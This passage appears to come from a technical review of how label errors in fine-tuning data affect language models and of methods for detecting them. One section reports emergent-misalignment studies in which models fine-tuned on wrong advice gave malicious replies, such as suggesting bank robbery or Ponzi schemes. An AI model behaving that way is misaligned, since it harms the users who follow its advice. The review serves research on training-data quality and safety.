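| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

All three scores in the bottom row are below the untuned model's 56.7. A model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. So a trace with a right answer can be a worse label than one with a wrong answer, and checking final answers would not detect the problem.

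Traces from a weak model can help a stronger one in the same way. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had smaller "teacher" models solve each maths problem once, then fine-tuned larger "student" models on the solutions. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Untuned | Wrong traces only | Right traces only | All traces |
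|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 59.8 | 58.7 |

Training on wrong traces gave students between 65% and 83% of the gain from training on right ones. The comparison is imperfect because each problem contributed only one trace, so the two sets contain different problems. The wrong set probably contains harder ones, and the sets may differ in size. Removing the wrong traces still helped every student, by 1 to 5 points compared with training on all the traces.

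*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports the newest and largest of these tests, which found an even smaller difference. Qwen3-4B made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 maths problems, producing 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Models fine-tuned only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of those fine-tuned on the right ones, and their gain over the untuned model was 94.7% as large. On general knowledge, science and coding tests, the averages differed by about a point.

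Adding wrong traces also helped when right ones were scarce. With 512 right traces, adding five times as many wrong ones raised the average maths score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew.

The models even improved on the problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on these problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for the version trained on correct traces. The researchers conclude that the models mainly learned how to work through a problem, not the particular answers. In support of this, they found that fine-tuning models on problems the models could already solve still raised their scores on other problems.

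### Where wrong traces fall well short

*Shape of Thought* found that training on wrong traces can work better than training on correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 40% after training on wrong traces from a larger Gemma model, and 38% after training on right ones. But the difference from human solutions is partly due to style. On another set of maths problems, Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30% to 37% when the larger Gemma model rephrased the human solutions used for training. Comparing right and wrong traces from the same model shows the effect of the errors more clearly.

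By that comparison, wrong traces were much worse on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Three models scored 16%, 18% and 21% after training on wrong traces, and 36%, 34% and 38% after training on right ones. Before tuning, all three scored 0% when given no worked examples, so they learned something even from the wrong traces. The researchers point out that Countdown needs a logically precise sequence of operations. A trace that misses the target doesn't show the model a sequence that works.

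How wrong a trace is matters as well. The researchers asked the larger Gemma model to write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right ones. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on competition maths fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The untuned model scored 12%, so training only on flawed traces made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong traces, in which the model had tried to find the right answer, gave 19%. At the start of training, the loss was almost the same on flawed traces (0.59) as on right ones (0.57), so a detector that relied on initial loss could barely have distinguished them.

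These results may understate the harm from wrong labels. The researchers report the highest accuracy each model reached at any point in training, and models tend to memorise wrong labels late. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could see more harm.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, separated errors in the steps from errors in the answer by always keeping the right answer and putting either right or wrong steps before it. The steps were short and easy to check. They gave the type of question and the relevant fact from a passage. The wrong steps gave the wrong type and the wrong fact.

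On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on wrong reasoning steps, 52.9% after training on right ones, and 60.3% after training on answers alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with right steps (82.0%) than with wrong ones (79.3%). Across three datasets, right steps gave the higher score in four of the seven comparisons and wrong steps in three. In short responses like these, the answer seems to matter far more than the steps leading to it.

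### Why a wrong letter can do more harm than a wrong trace

In a multiple-choice example, the letter is the only training signal, so if it is wrong, the model has nothing correct to learn from. A long trace has thousands of other tokens to learn from. After training on correct traces, Li and colleagues' model wrote about 4,000 tokens for a typical problem on MATH-500, their easiest benchmark. If a training trace of that length goes wrong at token 3,000, three quarters of its tokens still train the model on sound reasoning, and a wrong final number affects only a few tokens.

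*Shape of Thought* examined this on a small scale, using ten wrong traces from each of two models. Six from one model and seven from the other had only minor problems. Among the right traces, four of ten from the first model and two of ten from the second were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted some ways of choosing four courses twice and reached the right total of 9 by luck. The "right" and "wrong" sets in these experiments therefore differ less than their names suggest, which helps to explain why they lead to similar scores.

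*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) studied 601 traces with wrong answers and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. If the error comes at token 400, nine tenths of the trace may depend on it. The later steps can still be good examples of method, such as multiplying a wrong number correctly, but they are not evidence that the whole trace is sound.

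The two groups of experiments also differ in what the model had left to learn. Llama-3.1 8B could already answer most MMLU questions, so training on noisy answer letters was more likely to hurt it than help. The models in the trace experiments often had not yet learned to reason at length, and even a wrong trace shows how to do that. This low starting point may explain part of their apparent tolerance of wrong traces.

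None of these studies separates the two explanations. A direct test would use the same questions and wrong answers twice, once as bare answers and once at the end of a full trace. The evidence on traces also comes mostly from maths and code, where method matters a lot. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports the same pattern after training on science questions, but in law or medicine one false statement may be the main thing a model learns from a long response.

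The evidence also leaves out mistakes that many examples share. A model's failed attempts at thousands of problems go wrong in many different ways, so they are closer to random noise than to the repeated misreadings in BIRD, the text-to-SQL dataset. If every trace contained the same mistake, the model would probably learn it along with the method.

Reinforcement learning also shows some tolerance of wrong labels. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8 on maths before reinforcement learning, and 44.5, 38.7 and 36.1 after training with 10%, 30% and 50% wrong reference answers. However, the model was unlikely to produce these wrong answers itself. Wrong answers that a model does produce are more harmful because training rewards them.

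### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure every kind of harm. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security holes, gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on answers that are merely wrong can also cause this effect, known as emergent misalignment.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with a correct response, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set at a time and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

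Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the sets of correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Scoring may partly explain the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

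Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, the model learns from the wrong answers what kind of character would give them. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

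In those main experiments all the responses in a set were wrong, but the researchers also tested mixtures of right and wrong responses. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that technical performance and safety fell sharply when 10% of the training data was wrong. Beyond 10% to 25%, the deterioration could be tenfold or more, and the models became "catastrophically unreliable" when less than half of the data was correct. The paper compares these models with the original GPT-4o, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the decline. The 10% figure is best treated as a warning rather than a general threshold.

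Later studies found the effect in open models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), more than 95% of OLMo 3 7B's replies were aligned before fine-tuning, but over 40% were misaligned after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. How the errors are distributed may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it was spread over four fields, and that the data's greater variety did not fully explain the increase.

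*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier result that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil behaviour. The encouraging results on wrong traces are mainly accuracy scores, which would not reveal such a change. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, since a failed attempt at a solution is a different kind of text from a deliberately invalid one.

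The same distinction limits what emergent misalignment implies for ordinary noisy data. Wang and colleagues generated their wrong advice by telling a model to be wrong, so the errors had a common theme, which accidental errors such as a mistyped answer letter lack. When the same researchers fine-tuned on natural human data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

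Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, likewise found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. The pairs differed from the documents in both authorship and format, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

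## What can training signals and annotator records reveal?

Fine-tuning produces evidence about label errors as a by-product. Computing the loss requires the model's probability for every token of every response, so a developer can record these probabilities to see which responses were hard to learn. If the dataset also records who gave each label, the developer can look for annotators whose labels often look wrong. Neither method needs a second answer to the question, so both take less compute than comparing each label with new predictions.

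### Four scores from token probabilities

Weber-Genzel and colleagues adapted scores from work on classification datasets to find errors in instruction data. A higher score means a more suspect example. Let $p_{e,l}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $l$ of an $L$-token response during epoch $e$ of $E$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
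| Perplexity | $\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \log p_{e,l}\right)$ |
| Average probability | $-\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \frac{1}{L}\sum_l p_{e,l}$ |
| Minimum probability | $-\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \min_l p_{e,l}$ |
| Margin | $\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \left(\max_{y' \neq y_l} p_e(y') - p_{e,l}\right)$ |

The margin is the probability of the most probable other token minus the probability of the label's token. For the virus question, the model gives "pandemic" 0.90 and the wrong label 0.04, so the margin is +0.86. With the correct label, "pandemic", it would be −0.85.

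The four scores largely agree on one-letter responses but can conflict on longer ones. Suppose a four-token response ends in a wrong number, and the model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. A correct but oddly worded response gets 0.4 for each token. The wrong response has a higher perplexity (3.4 versus 2.5) and a smaller lowest probability (0.01 versus 0.4), so both of these scores flag it as the error. But its average probability is also higher (0.68 versus 0.40), so that score flags the correct response instead.

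Even so, average probability did best on *DONKII*. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained T5 models, an older family of language models from Google, for ten epochs on each part of the benchmark. They ranked the examples by each score and measured average precision, which is high when errors come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking's average precision is about equal to the share of examples that are errors. The table shows the results for the model size that did best on each part.

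| Part of *DONKII* | Errors | Model size | Chance | Perplexity | Average probability | Minimum probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Inserted | 60 million | 50.0 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Natural | 770 million | 34.9 | 33.4 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca | Natural | 60 million | 45.1 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 47.9 |

Minimum token probability was barely better than chance at detecting even the inserted errors, possibly because correct responses often contain one improbable token, such as a rare name.

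These figures are optimistic because a developer without marked errors cannot tell which model size works best. On Super-Natural Instructions, average probability scored 30.3 with the smallest model, which is worse than chance, and 38.9 with the largest. For a new dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the 220-million-weight model. It scored 81.7, 42.4 and 51.9 on the three parts, so it beat chance on natural errors by only about 7 points.

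### Why inserted errors are easier to find

Weber-Genzel and colleagues attribute the gap to detectors usually finding synthetic errors more easily than natural ones. The P3 errors may be easier to find because a response swapped in from another example usually has little to do with its new instruction, and because about half of the examples in those tasks remain correct, which lets the model learn what a normal response looks like. Average probability scored 89.4 on damaged responses but 68.0 on shortened prompts, where the response is still correct.

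Natural errors are different because a person or a model judged the answer plausible. They can also affect every example of a task, and the model then learns the mistake as a rule. For one prompt template, the published model T0 was trained on P3 examples that all had empty responses. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried that template, T0 always replied with an empty string. Once a model has learned to predict a wrong response, that response no longer has a high loss.

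Other errors don't show up in the response. On Alpaca's technical artifacts, such as a stray "NoInput", average probability scored 49.8, against a chance level of 48.4. It did much better on false facts and bad arithmetic, scoring 55.7 against a chance level of 29.8, although that result is based on only 14 errors.

Errors that affect a whole task are easier to find by scoring the task. Taking the median score of each task's examples raised the best average precision on Super-Natural Instructions from 48.1 to 69.3, with perplexity giving the higher figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ranking tasks is a different problem with its own chance level. But scoring whole tasks suits the processing errors found in converted datasets. Averaging over epochs also helped, as using only the final epoch lowered performance by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

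### Splitting the training set by loss

A score only ranks the examples, and the developer still has to decide where to cut. Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, let the losses determine the cut. If correct and wrong examples have different typical losses, a graph of all the losses should show two overlapping humps. *MANTRA* fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to the losses during training. To choose the number of curves, it minimises

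$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + k \ln n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the losses under the mixture, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. Each extra curve must therefore improve the fit by enough to justify its parameters.

With two curves, the probability that an example with loss $\ell$ belongs to the high-loss group is

$$P(\text{high} \mid \ell) = \frac{\phi_h\, N(\ell; \mu_h, \sigma_h^2)}{\phi_h\, N(\ell; \mu_h, \sigma_h^2) + \phi_c\, N(\ell; \mu_c, \sigma_c^2)}$$

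where $N$ is the height of a bell curve, $\mu$ its centre, $\sigma$ its width and $\phi$ the share of examples in it. The subscripts stand for the high-loss and clean groups. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training examples for CodeBERT, a small model for program code, the average loss in the third epoch was 4.45 on corrupted examples and 3.01 on the others. If both curves had a width of 0.5, an example with a loss of 4.0 would have a 20% chance of belonging to the high-loss group, and one with a loss of 4.45 a 77% chance.

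*MANTRA* drops examples that persistently behave like noise, but only after three epochs on one task and five on the other. The delay matters because clean examples can have higher loss than corrupted ones early in training. In the first epoch, another small model, CodeT5+, had an average loss of 2.14 on clean examples and 1.74 on corrupted ones. By the second epoch, the averages were 0.30 for clean examples and 0.57 for corrupted ones.

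Zhao and colleagues tested five code models on two tasks, with 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% noise. In one task the model summarises code, and the corrupted summaries were random tokens. In the other it classifies the purpose of a code change, such as fixing a bug, and the corrupted labels were randomly chosen wrong classes. Each cell below gives the score with no added noise, then the score at 15%. Summaries are scored by BLEU and classification by F1, which combines precision and recall.

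| Model | Summaries, plain | Summaries, *MANTRA* | Classification, plain | Classification, *MANTRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.2 → 17.7 | 18.3 → 18.1 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 67.9 → 56.9 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.7 → 16.9 | 17.5 → 17.8 | 68.2 → 61.3 | 67.9 → 67.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 14.8 → 11.5 | 12.4 → 11.2 | 68.8 → 59.6 | 72.0 → 69.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 14.7 → 13.6 | 14.5 → 14.5 | 68.5 → 58.6 | 64.2 → 64.8 |
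| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.9 → 2.7 | 12.0 → 9.5 | 58.7 → 44.8 | 61.1 → 52.3 |

At 15% noise, *MANTRA* beat plain fine-tuning in nine of the ten comparisons, though by only 0.1 points for CodeBERT on classification. The exception was CodeLlama on summarization, which scored lower with *MANTRA* at every noise level. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes an improvement for all models on both tasks.

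Among the large models, CodeLlama also had the losses on summaries that split most clearly into two humps. StarCoder2 and Qwen showed no clear split on summaries, yet *MANTRA* helped both, and Qwen's gain on summaries was the largest overall. So the size of the benefit did not depend simply on how well the losses separated. Removing the hardest examples may also have steadied training that was close to collapse.

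These tests were fairly easy for a loss-based method, because random tokens make a far less plausible summary than a natural mistake would. The classification scores are also imprecise, because the test set contains only 88 code changes, so one prediction can move the score by about a point.

### Who gave the label

A single surprising label could result from an error or a hard question. If one annotator's labels are repeatedly surprising, the better explanation is that the annotator is unreliable. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a loss function.

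Imagine that an annotator either knows the answer or guesses. With probability $\beta$ the annotator gives an answer that follows the model's current probabilities, which stand in for the unknown truth. Otherwise the annotator picks one of the $K$ options at random. The probability of seeing label $y$ is then

$$P(y) = \beta\, p_y + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

where $p_y$ is the model's probability for that option. *REALM* minimises $-\log P(y)$ over all the labels. It learns a separate $\beta$ for each annotator at the same time as the model's weights, without ever seeing a verified answer. If every $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to the usual loss.

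Differentiating the loss shows how it protects the model. The score of option $k$ moves in proportion to

$$r\,(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k), \qquad r = \frac{\beta\, p_y}{\beta\, p_y + (1-\beta)/K}$$

This is the usual movement multiplied by $r$, the probability that the annotator was not guessing. This factor serves the same purpose as the trust $\gamma$ in the general formula for treating a suspect label, but *REALM* calculates $r$ from the annotator's record.

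The earlier virus question has four options, and the model gives 0.90 to C (right) and 0.04 to B (wrong). One annotator has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and another has 0.1.

| Annotator | Label given | $r$ | Movement of the labelled option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, $\beta = 0.9$ | C | 0.97 | +0.10 |
| Reliable, $\beta = 0.9$ | B | 0.59 | +0.57 |
| Unreliable, $\beta = 0.1$ | C | 0.29 | +0.03 |
| Unreliable, $\beta = 0.1$ | B | 0.02 | +0.02 |

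Under the standard loss, the wrong B would rise by 0.96 regardless of which annotator chose it. Under *REALM*, the label has almost no effect when it comes from the unreliable annotator but still has a substantial effect when it comes from the reliable one. The label also changes the annotator's $\beta$, which rises if the model gives the label a probability above $1/K$ and falls if the probability is lower. Here $1/K$ is 0.25 and B's probability is below it, so choosing B lowers $\beta$ for either annotator.

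Although Ghiasvand and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the probability that a label is right, a guess is also right one time in $K$. If the model has learned the correct answers, an annotator's accuracy is $a = \beta + (1-\beta)/K$, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{Ka - 1}{K - 1}$$

An annotator who is right half the time should therefore get a $\beta$ of 0.33 with four options, 0.38 with five and 0 with two. *REALM* learned values of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.01 for such an annotator on three datasets with those numbers of options. On two other datasets, its estimates were much too high.

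### *REALM* on real and simulated annotators

For the main test, Ghiasvand and colleagues used four classification datasets that include every annotator's labels. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 already trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model. Each example has one label in the first two columns and all of its labels in the rest. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates which classes each annotator confuses and then infers each example's most likely true label.

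| Dataset | Plain, one label | *REALM*, one label | Plain, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | *REALM*, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

*REALM* had the best result on the first three datasets, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points across two model sizes. The gain was largest where each example had only one label, which rules out both voting and Dawid–Skene. On personal attacks, it came within 3 points of the 96.3 that the same model reached with verified labels. It made almost no difference on emotions, because the labels came from trained raters of similar reliability.

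Ghiasvand and colleagues used real labels but an artificial mix of annotators. They kept only those who agreed most and least with the verified answers, such as the top and bottom 150 for personal attacks. An ordinary group would include many annotators in between and would probably give a smaller gain.

*REALM* was also tested with simulated groups of three annotators on five multiple-choice datasets. It beat plain fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The biggest gains came when one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. In that setting, with random wrong answers, the largest model averaged 64.4 across the five datasets with *REALM* and 47.1 with plain fine-tuning.

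More than half of that 17-point gain comes from PIQA, a dataset with two options per question. The two poor annotators were right 10% of the time, so they almost always chose the wrong answer, although the paper calls them "near-random". Across the three annotators, 63% of the labels were wrong, which is above the 50% limit for two options. Plain fine-tuning therefore learned to choose the wrong answer and scored 26.3, while *REALM* scored 76.5. Without PIQA, the average gain is about 9 points.

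*REALM*'s formula could rate the two poor annotators on PIQA as reliable and ignore the good one. Flan-T5's prior knowledge presumably prevented this. The method therefore needs a model that starts with some knowledge of the right answer, though it doesn't need a second answer to each question.

In the simulation of systematic noise, some of the intended errors on PIQA and PubMedQA were correct labels. Each annotator's wrong answers were meant to fall a fixed number of places after the right one in the list of options. By the paper's formula, the shifts are one, two and three places if the annotators are numbered from zero. A shift of two leads back to the right answer with PIQA's two options, as does a shift of three with PubMedQA's three. This would explain why plain fine-tuning's PIQA scores in this test are the same for all three groups of annotators at every model size, and why *REALM*'s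 seven defeats on PubMedQA all occurred in this test.

The other three datasets have enough options for the test to work. With one good annotator and two poor ones, the largest model gained between 2.5 and 10.5 points on them, so *REALM* tolerates errors that follow a pattern peculiar to one person. It does not protect against errors that every annotator makes. If all the annotators leave out the Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind, as happened in BIRD, their labels agree and they all appear reliable.

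*REALM* also needs annotator identities, which many published datasets leave out. It needs a fixed set of labels too, because the term $(1-\beta)/K$ has no obvious equivalent for free text, where a random guess could be any string of words. Each annotator has a single $\beta$ for the whole task, so the method can't represent someone who is excellent on cardiology but poor on dermatology. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested no model with more than 780 million parameters.

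### Limiting the influence of errors without relabelling

*REALM* weights whole labels, but a long response may contain only a few tokens that deserve less weight. XTF, introduced by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, leaves selected tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

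A token belongs to the set $N$ if it receives very little attention when the model reads the whole example, if the model already predicts it with a probability above 95%, or if its meaning is far from the subject of the dataset. The model still reads these masked tokens as context but doesn't learn to produce them.

Over ten combinations of model and training method, XTF raised average accuracy on school maths from 37.1 with plain fine-tuning to 45.7, and on PubMedQA from 30.4 to 37.1. By comparison, dropping the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity gave 41.4 and 31.4. XTF's results depend a good deal on the cut-offs. For one model that scored 42.9 on maths with plain fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues tried 27 settings that changed the share of tokens each test masked by at most 3 percentage points. The scores ranged from 44.3 to 56.2, and the highest came from the default setting, which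 they report as the main result.

XTF targets tokens that teach the model little, which Yang and colleagues call "noise", rather than wrong labels. They added no errors to the data. The second test works against error detection because it removes tokens the model already predicts and keeps those to which it assigns low probability. In the Alpaca response that gives a mean of 6.4 instead of 6.8, XTF might mask the predictable words around the number and still train the model on the number itself.

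Merdjanovska and colleagues aim at wrong labels and treat each type of error separately. Their method, for named entity recognition, takes the words where the model's prediction differs from the label, fits a two-part mixture to the model's confidence on them, and leaves one part out of the loss. As the equations are written, it leaves out the part where the model is less confident. A label therefore stays in training when the model firmly contradicts it, which is the opposite of what one might expect from an error detector.

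The variants differ in which disagreements between the label and the model they can mask. One can mask only words labelled as non-entities that the model predicts are entities. These words are likely to be missed entities. With the small model DistilBERT, this variant raised average F1 on biomedical text from 69.6 to 70.7, while a single rule for all disagreements lowered it to 64.4. On news text, the missed-entity variant didn't help, but a variant for words labelled as entities raised average F1 from 73.7 to 75.7.

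Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing something about the errors, and even the best rule recovers little of the performance lost to them. The best variant for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points on average. In the same study, training on clean labels instead of a language model's labels raised F1 by 9 to 17 points.

*Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (2025), which Zhao and colleagues mention among earlier approaches, uses an asymmetric form of LoRA in which several small added modules, called experts, share some of their weights. During training, the method deliberately injects generated noise into one of them, the "poisoning expert". The developer switches this expert off when using the model, so the answers come from the experts that learned the task. The paper reports good accuracy and robustness without cleaning the data. The approach seems most promising if real errors resemble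 the generated ones, since the other experts could still learn a mistake that looks like ordinary task data.

### When a correct example looks wrong

Every score based on loss has trouble distinguishing mislabelled answers from correct answers that the model doesn't know. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.04 both to the wrong key for the virus question and to the right key for a question about a rare disease. If the most likely alternative answer also has the same probability in both cases, each of the four *DONKII* scores is the same for both examples, and no cut-off can separate them. Later epochs may help if similar examples teach the model about the disease, but not if the fact appears only once in the data.

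Filtering can discard many correct examples even when errors are easy to spot. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are wrong and another 1,000 are correct but just as surprising to the model. Dropping all 1,500 removes every error but also discards two correct examples for each wrong one. Losing correct examples may explain some of *MANTRA*'s results with no added noise, where StarCoder2's classification score fell from 68.5 to 64.2 and CodeLlama's summary score fell from 14.8 to 12.4.

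The discarded examples may also be the most useful, so XTF keeps surprising tokens. An annotator's record helps a little, since *REALM* gives a surprising label far more weight when it comes from a reliable annotator. But *REALM* estimates reliability from the model's own predictions, so the labels of a specialist who is often right where the model is wrong would gradually count for less.

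## Can a panel of model predictions find the wrong labels?

A model can also check a label by answering the question itself. A panel is a set of such answers, and a detector flags an example when the panel and the label disagree. The panel also supplies an alternative answer, which a loss does not. Panels find random label errors well but miss many of the errors that the models would make themselves, and different models share a large part of their mistakes.

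### RobustFT's detection step

Luo and colleagues build RobustFT's panel from the model that they are about to fine-tune. The model first answers every question directly. It then answers each question again by a longer route, in which it reasons step by step, reflects on that reasoning, and reasons again in the light of the reflection. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $q$ for the question, the two answers are

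$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{M}(q), \qquad \hat{y}^{\text{reas}} = \mathcal{M}_{\text{Reas}}\big(q,\ \mathcal{M}_{\text{Refl}}(\mathcal{M}_{\text{Reas}}(q, \cdots))\big)$$

Neither formula includes the label, so a wrong label can't influence the answers. A component called the Checker then compares both answers with the label. If all three are consistent, the example goes into the presumed-clean set. Otherwise, RobustFT flags it.

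The experts in the paper's "multi-expert collaborative system" are one model prompted in two ways. Luo and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method needs no outside model. They added the second answer because they think models hallucinate too often, and too confidently, for a single prediction to be reliable. Reasoning at length can correct a slip in the direct answer, such as a wrong sum, but it is less likely to correct a false fact the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned to call a worldwide outbreak "endemic" will probably give the same answer after reasoning.

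The description of the method gives the Checker's inputs and output but not the rule that connects them. If the direct and reasoned answers to the virus question are both C and the label is B, any sensible rule would flag the label. If the direct answer is B instead, a strict rule would still flag the label because the reasoned answer contradicts it, but a lenient rule would accept it because the direct answer supports it.

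Whether the Checker is strict or lenient matters a good deal, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. It assumes 1,000 four-option questions with 30% random label noise, and two predictions that err independently and are each right 65% of the time, which is about what the untuned Llama-3.1 8B scores on MMLU. A strict Checker then accepts 300 examples, 4 of them mislabelled, while a lenient one accepts 680, 66 of them mislabelled.

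The missing rule is a bigger problem for free text, because an exact comparison would flag almost everything. The Checker would have to compare meanings and decide how much error to tolerate in a long response. A language model could make that decision, but it would add its own errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid. The largest error was 17.6% for the worst single judge and still 14.8% for the majority verdict. RobustFT's experiments barely test this problem, since four of the five datasets have a fixed list of answers and the fifth, Drop, has short answers.

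### A thousand questions with random errors

When one model is prompted twice, its errors are unlikely to be independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, the two predictions always match, so the panel acts as a single predictor that is right 65% of the time. The strict and lenient rules then give the same result for the 1,000 questions.

The panel's answer matches 65% of the 700 correct labels, or 455, and the panel flags the other 245. Of the 300 wrong labels, it flags 195 because its answer is correct. On the remaining 105, its answer is also wrong. With three wrong options, that answer matches the randomly chosen wrong label a third of the time, so the panel accepts 35 of these labels and flags 70.

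In total, the panel accepts 490 examples, 35 of them mislabelled, and flags 510, of which 245 have correct labels. It catches 265 of the 300 errors, and the noise rate falls from 30% in the full set to 7% among the accepted examples. But the flagged set is a poor list of errors because nearly half of its labels are correct, and whatever a method does next with it puts those 245 labels at risk.

More generally, let $a$ be the panel's accuracy, $\varepsilon$ the noise rate, and $s$ the chance that the panel and a wrong label give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the panel's errors fall on correctly and wrongly labelled questions alike, the noise rate among accepted examples is

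$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-a)s}{(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a)s}$$

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers to a question with $K$ options, then $s = 1/(K-1)$. With four options and the same panel, 15% of the accepted set would be wrong at a noise rate of 50%, and 30% at a noise rate of 70%. With two options, every shared error is also a match, so 19% of the accepted set would be wrong even at a noise rate of 30%.

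### LAFT and NoiseAL, two earlier designs

Before RobustFT, researchers used a fixed large language model to help fine-tune a small classifier. *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, LAFT. The large model classifies each text and gives a confidence for every class. If its top class matches the label, LAFT treats the label as correct.

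LAFT sorts the remaining examples a second time, because the large model is often the one that is wrong. It averages the large model's confidence over several reworded versions of the text and also uses the confidence of the small model, BERT. When neither model is confident about any class, LAFT treats the example as hard but probably labelled correctly, and gives priority to the original label. When at least one is confident, LAFT treats the label as wrong and trains BERT on the large model's confidences instead. The confidence cut-off for BERT rises during training because BERT becomes more confident.

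With 20% random noise, 99.5% of the accepted labels were correct on a dataset of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, and 99.0% on news articles with four. The large model was right on only 75% of the newsgroup posts and 81% of the news articles, but the formula above predicts 99.6% and 98.1% from those accuracies alone. So the accepted labels were nearly all correct more because the noise was random than because the model was good.

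The second sort was also useful, because confidence removed a good share of the false alarms. By the same arithmetic, about 50% of the labels that the large model disputed on the newsgroup posts were wrong, and about 56% on the news articles. Among the labels that LAFT finally treated as wrong, the large model had the right answer for 69% and 76% respectively, so at least that many were wrong.

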